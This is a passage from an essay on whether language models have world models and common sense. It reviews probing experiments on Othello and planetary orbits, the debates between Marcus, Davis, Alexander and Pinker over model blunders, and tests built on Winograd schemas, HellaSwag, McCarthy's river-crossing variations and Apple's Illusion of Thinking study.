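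Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned many local rules. They found something similar in Othello, where one network often drew the board wrongly but still got the set of legal moves exactly right, as though it kept only the information about the board that it needed to predict legal moves. But the networks had learned something about the board from their training. After further training to judge whether black or white had more discs, one network was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a network of the same design that lacked the earlier training.

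*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits partly to the way coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not calculate distances or forces.

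Liu and colleagues trained new networks directly on the coordinates, in a simpler setting with one planet and the same sun each time. A network that could use 100 earlier positions represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.998, but the force only roughly, at about 0.9. It had learned Kepler's description of the orbits rather than Newton's. A network that could use only the last two positions represented the force with an *R*² of 0.999. Two positions are enough because they give the planet's position and velocity, from which Newton's law determines where it goes next.

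A network can learn a coherent model of an orbit, and the model it learns depends on what helps it predict. The network that used more past positions predicted better, and it did not need to compute forces to do so. Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's law by deciding beforehand that only the last two positions mattered, which they knew because they already knew the law. McCarthy wanted machines to make that kind of choice themselves.

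### One world model or many rules?

Most of this evidence comes from small networks or from language models that are several generations old. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not release the weights, so outside researchers cannot probe these models and must judge them from their answers.

Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the orbit experiment on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the rest. The prompt did not mention that the outcomes were the strength of the gravitational force. Most of the results were poor.

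Anyone who thinks of gravity can solve this problem with simple arithmetic. In the example that Vafa and colleagues print, one position is (−26.06, −7.01) and its outcome is 0.0000290767. The squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01², or 728.3, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. This product is the same for every position, so the outcome at the last one, (−20.28, −15.66), must be 0.0212 divided by 656.5, or about 0.0000323. Newton's law certainly appeared many times in the models' training text. Having to write out 450 numbers may explain some of the errors, and the test covered only five solar systems, but it looks as though the models often failed to recognize that Newton's law applied here, even though they could have recited it.

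Other recent tests also suggest that models rely on local rules. *LLM world models are mental* (2025) asked models for the mechanical advantage of pulley systems, the factor by which a system multiplies the force on the rope. GPT-4o did best, with 26.1 per cent correct, and the models seem to have estimated the answer by counting pulleys. That rule is unreliable because a pulley fixed to the ceiling gives no advantage, while one that moves with the load doubles the force. The paper nevertheless found mixed support for world models. In *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), GPT-4o and a large Qwen model could follow a traveller's turns over short routes but lost track on longer ones. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the coordinates of places, the distances between them and the limit below which two places counted as close. Although the prompt contained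 everything they needed, the models applied concepts such as closeness weakly and inconsistently.

The evidence therefore suggests that language models have real but partial representations of some things and rely on rules of limited scope for others. How much of each researchers find depends on the test. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), which compares the search for world models with economists' search for theories, notes that different ways of evaluating a world model can lead to different conclusions, as they did for Othello. The newest models may well have more coherent representations than those of 2025, but these experiments cannot show whether they do.

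### From boards to open situations

In these experiments, every world with a known right answer is a bounded informatic situation. An Othello board, for example, has 64 squares, each black, white or empty. The same-state test works only for a world that can be described as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, which Vafa and colleagues give as its main limitation. Their orbit test also requires researchers to specify the world model they are looking for. No one can write that specification for the common sense informatic situation, so neither method can test directly whether a language model succeeds there.

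The failures are still informative. A system that gets lost on a fixed street map after one unexpected turn could hardly manage a journey where strikes, parades and forgotten passports may also matter. Success at a board game is less informative, because the game's designer has already decided that only the positions on the board matter.

The Llama 2 results come closer to McCarthy's problem, because nobody chose geography as the subject of the training text. Gurnee and Tegmark found that a probe could read a place's location only slightly better when the prompt asked for its latitude and longitude. The model computed the location anyway, presumably because some later word might depend on it. A language model seems to retrieve many facts about a thing as soon as the text names it, and later steps can use whichever ones help. This works less well when the text includes irrelevant material.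 When Gurnee and Tegmark put ten random tokens before each name, the probes' accuracy fell more than they had expected.

McCarthy thought people reason with approximate concepts and within limited contexts, and he did not require one coherent model of everything. A large collection of local rules might therefore be enough for a system that could tell which rule fitted each case. For example, counting pulleys is a reasonable shortcut for some pulley systems, but it is a mistake to use it for others.

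## What happened to the failures that critics pointed to?

A system that relies on local rules will fail wherever none of its rules fits. Critics of language models have looked for such cases by writing short questions that any adult could answer. The oldest collections are old enough to compare several generations of models on the same questions.

### Cookies, keys and grape juice

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published examples of how OpenAI's GPT-2 finished sentences he had given it. For a prompt that put one cookie on each of four plates, GPT-2 gave the total as 24 cookies. It wrote that a person who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Marcus concluded that the attempt to learn everything from text had failed despite every advantage, and that it was time to consider other approaches.

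In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of these sentences on a newer version of GPT-3 for *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, a post on his site Astral Codex Ten. GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. It gave the number of cookies as four and the islander's language as Greek. For each sentence, Alexander also tried a similar one of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples, and he found no sign of this.

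One of the remaining errors concerned a person who leaves some keys in a pub and goes home. The prompt ends "My keys are now", and GPT-3 continued "in my purse". When Alexander asked directly where the keys were, GPT-3 answered correctly. People seldom write "my keys are now" about keys that haven't moved, so "in my purse" was a reasonable way to continue the text, though the wrong answer to the riddle. Like McCarthy's student with the barometer, the model had to infer from the setting what kind of answer the examiner wanted, and half a sentence gave it little context. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-3 answered the GPT-2 examples well when they were written into a conversation with Stephen Hawking.

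By then Marcus and Ernest Davis had written a harder set of tests. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the 157 tests listed in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020, included the best known ones. In one, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice and drink it. GPT-3 added, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw.

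### Who chose the questions?

Marcus and Davis first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and threw out those that the game answered reasonably. If the game and GPT-3 had been the same system, this filtering would have left only failures. They did not record how many prompts they threw out, and they warned that their totals of 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers were essentially meaningless. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the individual failures were misleading too, because there might have been a hundred unrecorded successes for each one.

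nostalgebraist also disliked the marking. In one prompt a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses, and GPT-3 had the diner share a neighbour's spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this wrong because nobody in a restaurant does that. But nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either.

These objections rule out any estimate of how often GPT-3 went wrong, but a single example, such as its story ending in which someone dies after drinking grape juice, is enough to support the claim that it sometimes failed in ways no person would.

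Alexander's own retest of the GPT-3 prompts had a selection problem too. He picked six that had failed, gave them to the newer version, and scored it 4.5 out of 6. He saw this as part of a cycle. A company releases an impressive model, and somebody, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says that these require true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critics find slightly less trivial ones. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that someone who retests only failures can detect improvement but not deterioration. If each answer were an independent draw with a 45 per cent chance of success, the rate in 2020, a model that hadn't improved would still get four or more of the six right about one time in four.

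Davis and Marcus then ran 80 of the prompts through the newer version of GPT-3. It succeeded on 50 per cent and failed on 40 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for each two years earlier, a difference that chance could easily produce. The newer version also did worse on some prompts. In 2020 GPT-3 had worked out that six frogs on a log, less two, plus three, make seven, but in 2022 it answered five. Its answers were less bizarre, though, and the strict marking hid some of the improvement. For example, the newer version advised a diner to ask the waiter for a spoon, but Davis and Marcus marked this as a failure because it also suggested a fork.

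In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that any given example was now more likely to get a right answer, but saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that the general phenomenon needed to replicate, not the particular strings of words. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning in a day with GPT-4. He would probably have won, since GPT-4 got about half of Davis's science problems wrong the following year.

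Others suspected that OpenAI was repairing its model one complaint at a time. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) reports that GPT-3 had earlier answered a nonsensical question about the effects of Donald Trump's tweets with elaborate inventions, but now gave the same sensible sentence every time. Such repairs could explain why a particular example no longer failed, but not why Alexander succeeded with sentences he had made up himself.

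### Pinker and Aaronson

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, published on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog in June 2022, the psychologist Steven Pinker thought that the argument over blunders mixed up two questions. The first, a scientific one, was whether human language works the way GPT-3 does. Pinker saw the blunders as evidence that it doesn't, along with GPT-3's need for half a trillion words of training, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, when children need only three years. The second was whether larger models were the way to build humanlike AI. Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" about whether each new model would avoid the last one's mistakes. He thought that the models lacked a model of the world.

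Pinker also thought that "general intelligence" was a meaningless idea. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected gadgets to keep improving, but he did not expect an all-purpose mind.

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence, but said that a machine that said whatever Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster, would surely count as superintelligent. He argued that if the brain is a kind of computer, such a machine is possible in principle, and whether anyone can build it is an engineering question. Pinker answered that Einstein's brilliance in physics did not extend to his ideas about world government, and that a thousandfold speed-up hardly helps a search through exponentially many theories. Aaronson replied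 that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's knack for finding shortcuts in that search.

Pinker defines intelligence much as McCarthy defines common sense, but McCarthy was concerned with environments that nobody has marked out in advance. His shopper goes from choosing meat to checking a flight without anyone handing her a different gadget. If a person has to pick the gadget, that person is still doing the part of the job that McCarthy wanted the machine to do. "General" can therefore mean something definite without being magical.

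Pinker also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could spoof one. That remark has not held up. Aaronson expected people to know by the end of the decade whether scaled-up models could reject absurd premises and produce original mathematical proofs. Models have since produced such proofs.

### The llama with a bell on its tail

The bet in Alexander's title concerned pictures. A commenter called Vitor had said that image generators could not follow complicated instructions because they lacked "an actual internal world model". Alexander bet him 100 dollars that the best generator available in June 2025 would get at least three of five prompts right, with ten attempts at each. One prompt asked for a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the history:

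| Date | Image generator | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | the same company |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

Alexander had declared victory in September 2022, but the labellers overruled him. GPT-4o needed only one attempt at each prompt, though it failed on a harder one that asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven holding a key. Alexander thinks that models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that people call the patterns "real understanding" once they are as deep as their own.

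In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that it showed a general ability to combine parts into wholes. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. That is a fair answer to the concern about training on the prompts, but it doesn't address the failures on Marcus's stage prompt.

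Alexander and Marcus largely agree that old failures disappear and new ones turn up, as happened with the question about walking to a car wash. Measuring how much effort it takes to find each new failure would test their views against each other. In 2022 Marcus allowed that breaking GPT-4 might take three paragraphs where one had been enough before. In 2025 he found half a dozen failures in GPT-4o's pictures in less than an hour, and he predicted that failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. No comparable figure exists for GPT-3, because nobody kept the prompts that the game had answered well.

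### The far side of the moon

One of Davis's questions has been reused often enough to show both halves of this pattern. In the 2022 rerun, an astronaut named Violet Blair stands in the Sea of Tranquility, on the near side of the moon, and looks towards the earth during a solar eclipse. In GPT-3's answer, she sees a black disk where the sun should be, which is what people on earth see. The moon is between the sun and the earth during a solar eclipse, so Violet would see the earth's sunlit side with a small round shadow moving across it.

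Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, turned this into eight multiple-choice questions, one for each combination of near or far side of the moon, lunar or solar eclipse, and looking towards the earth or the sun. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave them to o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It answered all the near-side questions correctly but gave the same answers for the far side, where an astronaut never sees the earth because the moon is in the way.

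Marcus and Davis used this example in their essay on common sense, along with problems about a pendulum and two particles. They called o1-preview "GPT-4o-preview", which hides that it was a reasoning model. The particles were phosphorus nuclei, which repel each other, but o1-preview had them attract. The pendulum hangs on a two-metre cord, and someone cuts the cord when the bob is ten degrees past the bottom of its swing. The bob is still rising then, but o1-preview had it moving downwards. This error changes the distance from the release point to the landing point from about 2.36 metres to 2.27, and Davis left the problem off his list of wrong answers.

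Elsewhere o1-preview was right by an odd route. Davis asked whether a trip from Caracas to Amarillo to Quebec and back runs clockwise. Most people would picture a map. The model took each city's longitude *x* and latitude *y* and calculated the signed area of the triangle:

`A = ½ [x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)]`

With rounded coordinates of (−67, 10), (−102, 35) and (−71, 47), *A* is about −600, and a negative area means the trip is clockwise. The formula treats the globe as a flat map cut at the 180th meridian, so it can fail for trips that cross that line, such as San Francisco to Tokyo to Perth. The formula is a good example of a local rule, though Davis did not test whether the model would have identified this limit.

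No one appears to have published a rerun of these questions on later models. A rerun now would prove little, because the answers have been online since 2023 and developers may have trained their models on them.

### Pronouns, endings and household tips

Researchers had also tried to build tests that would not depend on one critic's choice of examples. The most admired was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. It took its name from a sentence in Terry Winograd's thesis of 1972:

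"The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence."

Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it refers to the demonstrators. To tell the difference, a reader apparently has to know why a council might refuse a permit. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word suggests the same answer for both sentences, so it is right only half the time.

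Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, describe how the test went from nearly hopeless to nearly solved within about a year. In a 2016 contest, the best of six systems scored 58 per cent on a set of similar pronoun problems. In May 2019 a language model with some extra training reached 72.5 per cent on the standard collection of 273 sentences, and in November another reached 90.1 per cent. People scored about 92 per cent in most studies.

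The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks without advancing understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, Marcus and the student whose program scored 72.5 per cent, concluded that he was right. Word association can solve some of the sentences. If a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repairing, "it" is the roof, because people write about repairing roofs and not trees. Other researchers found only 37 such sentences among the 273, however. A program that got all of these right and guessed the rest would score about 57 per cent, so this flaw explains very little of the 90 per cent score. Stronger evidence for Hofstadter's view is that systems which chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for it, and that scores dropped when researchers tightened the marking and the training conditions.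 All this evidence concerns models from before 2023.

Larger replacement tests did not stay hard for models much longer. WinoGrande, from 2019, had about 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers. People scored 94 per cent and the best model initially scored 79.1, but by 2021 a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2. HellaSwag, also from 2019, involves choosing the most sensible of four endings to a description of an everyday activity. People scored about 95 per cent and models under 50. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reports that models had passed both tests by 2023.

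HellaSwag turned out to be a poor test. The first GPT model wrote its wrong endings, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) found utterly implausible ones in 85 per cent of the questions. One advises changing a car seat to improve its colour with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". When models saw only the endings, without the description, about 68 per cent of their choices stayed the same. The paper reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights answered 84 per cent of the full questions correctly and 62 per cent without the description, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Much of the score therefore measures whether a model can recognize garbled English.

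*PIQA* (2019) asks which of two ways of doing a household task would work. It was meant to show that learning about the world from language alone is limiting, and that knowledge should come from interaction with the world. Its successor, *Global PIQA* (2025), was built by more than 350 researchers and covers over 100 languages. The leading models did well overall, but on translated questions, their accuracy differed between languages by up to 68 percentage points. Household objects work the same way everywhere, so these gaps have to do with language. The models either read some languages badly or cannot use in them what they know in English. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) has begun to examine whether scores on such tests predict anything about other tasks.

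### What fixed the failures?

Increasing model size fixed some of the failures. GPT-3, essentially a much larger GPT-2, got many of Marcus's GPT-2 examples right. Meta's Llama 2 models allow a cleaner comparison. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports WinoGrande scores of 69.2 per cent for the model with 7 billion weights and 80.2 per cent for the one with 70 billion, so ten times the size removed about a third of the errors. At that rate, a model of this kind would need some 35 trillion weights to match people. But Google's Gemma 2 scored 83.7 per cent with only 27 billion weights, so better data and training methods could do more than size.

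The systems that beat the Winograd schemas in 2019 had learned from text alone, without images. This is evidence against the view that such questions require experience of the world, but it doesn't settle whether images help with spatial problems like the astronaut's.

Davis's 105 problems help separate the effect of tools from the effect of reinforcement learning. In 2023 GPT-4 could send questions to Wolfram Alpha, a program for mathematics and scientific data, or write and run its own code. The table counts only completely correct answers.

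| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with code | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical (32) | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| No calculation needed (53) | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Numerical, by Aaronson (20) | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| All (105) | 47 | 53 | 90 |

Reinforcement learning explains most of the jump, since OpenAI used it to train o1 from a base model with practically the same loss as GPT-4o. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) supports this explanation, because only the top reasoning models could solve its spatial tasks. Tools cannot explain the jump, as GPT-4 had them and still got half the problems wrong, and the gain was also large on problems that need no calculation. Some of Davis's answers may have leaked into o1-preview's training data, though he doubted that this mattered much.

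Supporters of scaling can say that general methods and more computation removed the failures, and that nobody had to write axioms about moons or grape juice. Marcus can say he predicted that models would need more than size. In 2022 he wrote that language models would remain weak at understanding the world unless developers combined them with symbolic systems, which are programs that work with explicit rules and facts. In a 2025 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, he said his main claim in 2022 had been that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve invented facts and poor reasoning. A commenter replied that new models handled all his GPT-2 examples.

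Marcus has a good case against scaling the data alone. But his remedy did less well on his own collaborator's test, where GPT-4 combined with Wolfram Alpha came last. The successful approach was more learning, from a reward instead of from text. It did not require the explicit representation of objects that Marcus and Davis had asked for, and it is closer to what Sutton recommends than to either side's position in 2022.

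Marcus's complaint about reliability is weaker than it was, but it still applies. In August 2025 he reported that GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules of chess. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) compared models' answers to a sample of real conversations. It found failures in 41.7 per cent of them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in under 10 per cent with newer models. Users gave no sign of noticing most of the remaining failures. Barandiaran and Almendros cite research suggesting that scaling can make errors harder to predict.

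They also wrote that tasks easy for people but hard for models were becoming scarcer, and named two sets of abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, as remaining examples. OpenAI's o3 had scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. In November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard conditions.

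## Can language models solve McCarthy's own test problems?

Marcus and Davis wrote many of their questions to expose weaknesses in the models of the day. McCarthy compiled his own test problems, about twenty variations on a single puzzle, before large language models existed, so he could not have chosen them to make those models fail.

### The missionaries and the dunce

Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The computer scientist Saul Amarel described each position with three digits, for the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. This solution takes eleven crossings:

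| Crossing | In the boat | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1, over | two cannibals | 310 |
| 2, back | one cannibal | 321 |
| 3, over | two cannibals | 300 |
| 4, back | one cannibal | 311 |
| 5, over | two missionaries | 110 |
| 6, back | one missionary, one cannibal | 221 |
| 7, over | two missionaries | 020 |
| 8, back | one cannibal | 031 |
| 9, over | two cannibals | 010 |
| 10, back | one cannibal | 021 |
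| 11, over | two cannibals | 000 |

There are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations of digits. The missionaries are safe only if they are all on one bank, or if each bank has as many missionaries as cannibals. That leaves 20 positions, of which the travellers can reach 16. A program can search these instantly, and McCarthy called writing such a program an elementary student exercise.

Most of the work of solving the puzzle is in formulating it, before the search begins. Amarel started from the puzzle in words and reformulated it five times, each time making it easier to solve. McCarthy wanted a machine that could get from the words to the digits by itself. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of his 1980 paper on circumscription, he showed what this involves by imagining a dunce who hears the puzzle and suggests crossing by a bridge half a mile upstream. You object that the puzzle mentions no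 bridge, and the dunce replies that "they don't say there isn't a bridge". You rule out bridges, and he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When you give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

The dunce can always raise another possibility, however many the puzzle rules out. Other people don't need a list of exclusions, because they assume that nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle mentions and what common knowledge implies. McCarthy noted that this assumption is partly a convention of puzzles. If six real people came up to you on a river bank with this problem, you would only be guessing that there was no bridge.

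### Twenty variations

A program that solves only the original puzzle might just print the eleven crossings. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, first presented in 1998, McCarthy (2003) therefore demanded a program that could use general knowledge about rivers and boats to solve a set of related problems. His variations test elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in an added fact without starting over. When people hear a sentence added to the puzzle, they agree on what the new problem is and can agree on whether a proposed solution works.

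Some of the added facts change nothing, such as the travellers having different hats that they may swap. Others, such as a bridge, make the puzzle trivial. In one variation a missionary is Jesus Christ, who can walk on the water beside a full boat, so four missionaries and four cannibals can cross. In another the boat leaks, and somebody has to bail while somebody rows.

In one of the variations, the missionaries can't row. McCarthy says this makes the puzzle impossible, because every solution puts two missionaries in the boat together at some point. To see why, suppose that no crossing carries more than one missionary. The first time a missionary is on the far bank, two are left on the starting bank, and everyone is safe only if two cannibals are with them. The position is 220, and somebody has to bring the boat back. If a cannibal comes back alone, three cannibals outnumber the two missionaries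 there. If the missionary comes back, alone or with the cannibal, all three missionaries are on the starting bank again. The same thing happens on every later attempt, so the starting bank never has fewer than two missionaries. A solution therefore needs a crossing with two missionaries in the boat, and neither can row.

The puzzle is harder to work out if only one missionary and one cannibal can row. McCarthy says only that it is still solvable. The solution in the table no longer works, because different cannibals row back alone at crossings 4 and 8. But the travellers can make an extra round trip after crossing 6. The missionary who rows takes the cannibal who rows to the far bank and brings back the cannibal who was there. The cannibal who rows can then make the later return trip alone, and the plan takes thirteen crossings.

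The same plan helps with a variation in which a cannibal alone in the boat steals it with a probability of 1/10. McCarthy gave the chance of success as 0.9. That is right if each cannibal either is or isn't a thief by nature, and the travellers always let the same one row alone. If every solo trip is a separate risk, their best chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, because any plan includes at least two such trips. McCarthy was aware of both readings and wanted a language that could express them. He also wrongly said that, with a boat for three, four missionaries and four cannibals could cross but five of each could not. In September 2003 he added a note that Joohyung Lee had shown that five of each can cross.

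McCarthy admitted that he did not know how to write axioms that would tolerate all, or even most, of his variations. He expected researchers using other methods to face the same problem, and said "maybe they just haven't noticed it yet".

### Seventeen problems for the models of 2024

Joohyung Lee returned to the puzzle two decades later. In January 2025 he and Adam Ishay published a test of language models on 17 problems about actions, including several of McCarthy's variations.

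| System | Problems solved, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 3 |
| GPT-4, writing and running code | 5 |
| o1-preview | 7 |
| Ishay and Lee's own system, unaided | 7 |
| Ishay and Lee's own system, with manual corrections | 17 |

The models often gave the standard solution to variations where it didn't work, or declared solvable variations impossible. Several rounds of human feedback pointing out the errors usually did not lead to a correct answer. A model that gives the standard eleven crossings when only two of the travellers can row has matched the familiar puzzle without accounting for the added sentence, which shows a lack of elaboration tolerance.

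In Ishay and Lee's own system, a language model translates the English problem into an action language, a formal notation for actions and their effects, and a conventional program then searches for a plan. The search makes no mistakes, so any wrong answer comes from the translation. McCarthy deliberately skipped translation in 1998 because he didn't yet have a logical language to translate into. The language model translated seven problems without help, but a person had to correct the other ten translations by hand, about three times per problem. That is a good result for an expert-supervised tool, but McCarthy wanted the machine, not the expert, to provide an accurate account of the situation before any search begins.

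Seventeen problems are too few to rank systems that differ by two or three answers. The models also date from 2024, and the only reasoning model among them, o1-preview, was an early one. A good score from a current model on McCarthy's own list would be hard to interpret, because his answers have been online for more than twenty years and may be in its training data. One sign of copying would be repeating his mistaken claim that five pairs can't cross in a boat for three.

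### Apple's river

The best-known river-crossing test comes from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be raised step by step. In the river crossing, several actors each have an agent, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.

This is McCarthy's puzzle with each actor paired with a particular agent. The agents correspond to the missionaries and the actors to the cannibals. If the cannibals on a bank outnumber the missionaries, at least one actor there lacks their own agent, so any solution for actors and agents also solves the original. With three pairs and a boat for two, the eleven crossings in the table still work if the right people make each crossing. At crossing 5, for example, the two agents must be those whose actors are already across.

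Shojaee and colleagues gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Beyond a certain size, which varied between models, accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four puzzles. Near that point the models also wrote fewer intermediate steps, though they had room for more. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves. But it failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, typically managing about four valid moves. With three pairs, the fifth crossing is the first at which it matters which individuals go, so the model may have been following the familiar solution without keeping track of who was who. Shojaee and colleagues also suggested that the models had seldom seen the larger river crossings in training, because the web contains few examples.

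The study had a serious flaw. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he wrote largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that Apple had used a boat for three in every case with more than three pairs. Such a boat can take at most five pairs across, which is close to the limit that McCarthy got wrong and Lee corrected in 2003. The cases with six or more pairs were therefore impossible, and the marking program had counted every attempt at them as a failure. Lawsen added that the models had received zero for correctly recognizing impossible problems, but he gave no example of a model recognizing one. His objection does not apply to the failure with three pairs, since that case is solvable.

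Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the river test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases and running each ten times. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, including the case that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. With a boat for four, it reliably took 100 pairs across. It did worst with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where it also wrote the most intermediate steps.

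The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. In a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. Everybody is always with their own agent, so no crossing can break the rules, and the 197 crossings simply alternate between two pairs going over and one pair returning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, puts the number of conceivable positions at 2²ⁿ⁺¹ for *n* pairs, or about 3 × 10⁶⁰ for 100 pairs and only 2,048 for five. The five-pair puzzle is still harder, because hardly any sequence of moves works and there is no simple routine to repeat.

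Lawsen also argued that models failed the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long. A tower of 15 disks needs 32,767 moves, or some 330,000 tokens, while Apple's limit was 64,000. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the moves, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials. But that program appears in many textbooks, and a model that reproduces it is doing much the same as McCarthy's cheating program, which just prints the answer. Accuracy also collapsed at about eight or nine disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen replied that models choose to stop early. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. Length therefore explains only some of the failures.

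Together, these studies show that reasoning models of mid-2025 could solve many such puzzles but lost track in others that a patient person could solve with six coins and a sheet of paper. They don't support Apple's suggestion that the models were approaching a fundamental barrier, because a different model soon solved the three-pair case.

### Keeping track of what changes

Most river-crossing tests require a model to find a plan, so a failure may come from poor search. The benchmarks in *ProRAC* remove the need to search by giving the model the starting state and the list of actions. The model must determine what is true afterwards or whether an action is possible.

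A language model carries out all three steps of the method. It first picks out the initial state, the actions and the question. Then a separate call to the model handles each action, checking whether its preconditions hold and writing out the new state of every object. Finally, the model compares the question with the final state. On a set of questions about stacking blocks, this raised GPT-4o's scores from between 89 and 97 per cent to 100. In a harder domain called Mystery, its score on questions about the effects of actions rose from 45.5 per cent to 91.3, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 52.2 to 100. Writing down the state does not always help, though. In one task about tracking the state of a grid, GPT-4o's score fell from 80 per cent to 53.3.

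The remaining errors resemble the frame, ramification and qualification problems. The model has to copy every unchanged fact into each new state and may miscopy one, which is a form of the frame problem. Missing an indirect effect is a ramification error, and letting an action go ahead without a required condition is a qualification error. But the tests pose a mild form of the qualification problem, because the model only has to check a list of each action's preconditions and effects that a person has already written. McCarthy's difficulty was that nobody can complete such a list for real actions.

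### A guide without a map

Oka's test, in which models advise a visitor on the way to a library, is the only one of these designed to measure relevance directly. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o scored highest, ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash with 44.6 points out of 60 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 41.0. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because GPT-4o marked the answers on six criteria worth ten points each, and only one is about selecting relevant information. Others reward clear explanation, logical consistency and flexibility, which any fluent answer is likely to show.

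The prompt also mentions a café on a street, a hospital and a station, but not where the library is or how the streets connect, so there is no best route for a marker to check. Oka used one prompt, ran it five times per model, and had no human scores for comparison. One result among the small models suggests that the test partly measures how well a model follows instructions. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights averaged 5.4, and the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions averaged 27.8. The additional training may have taught it more about answering in the expected form than about streets.

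Small differences between the leading models therefore mean very little here. The large gap between them and the smallest models is probably real, since several of the smallest gave no usable answer.

### What a puzzle with rules can show

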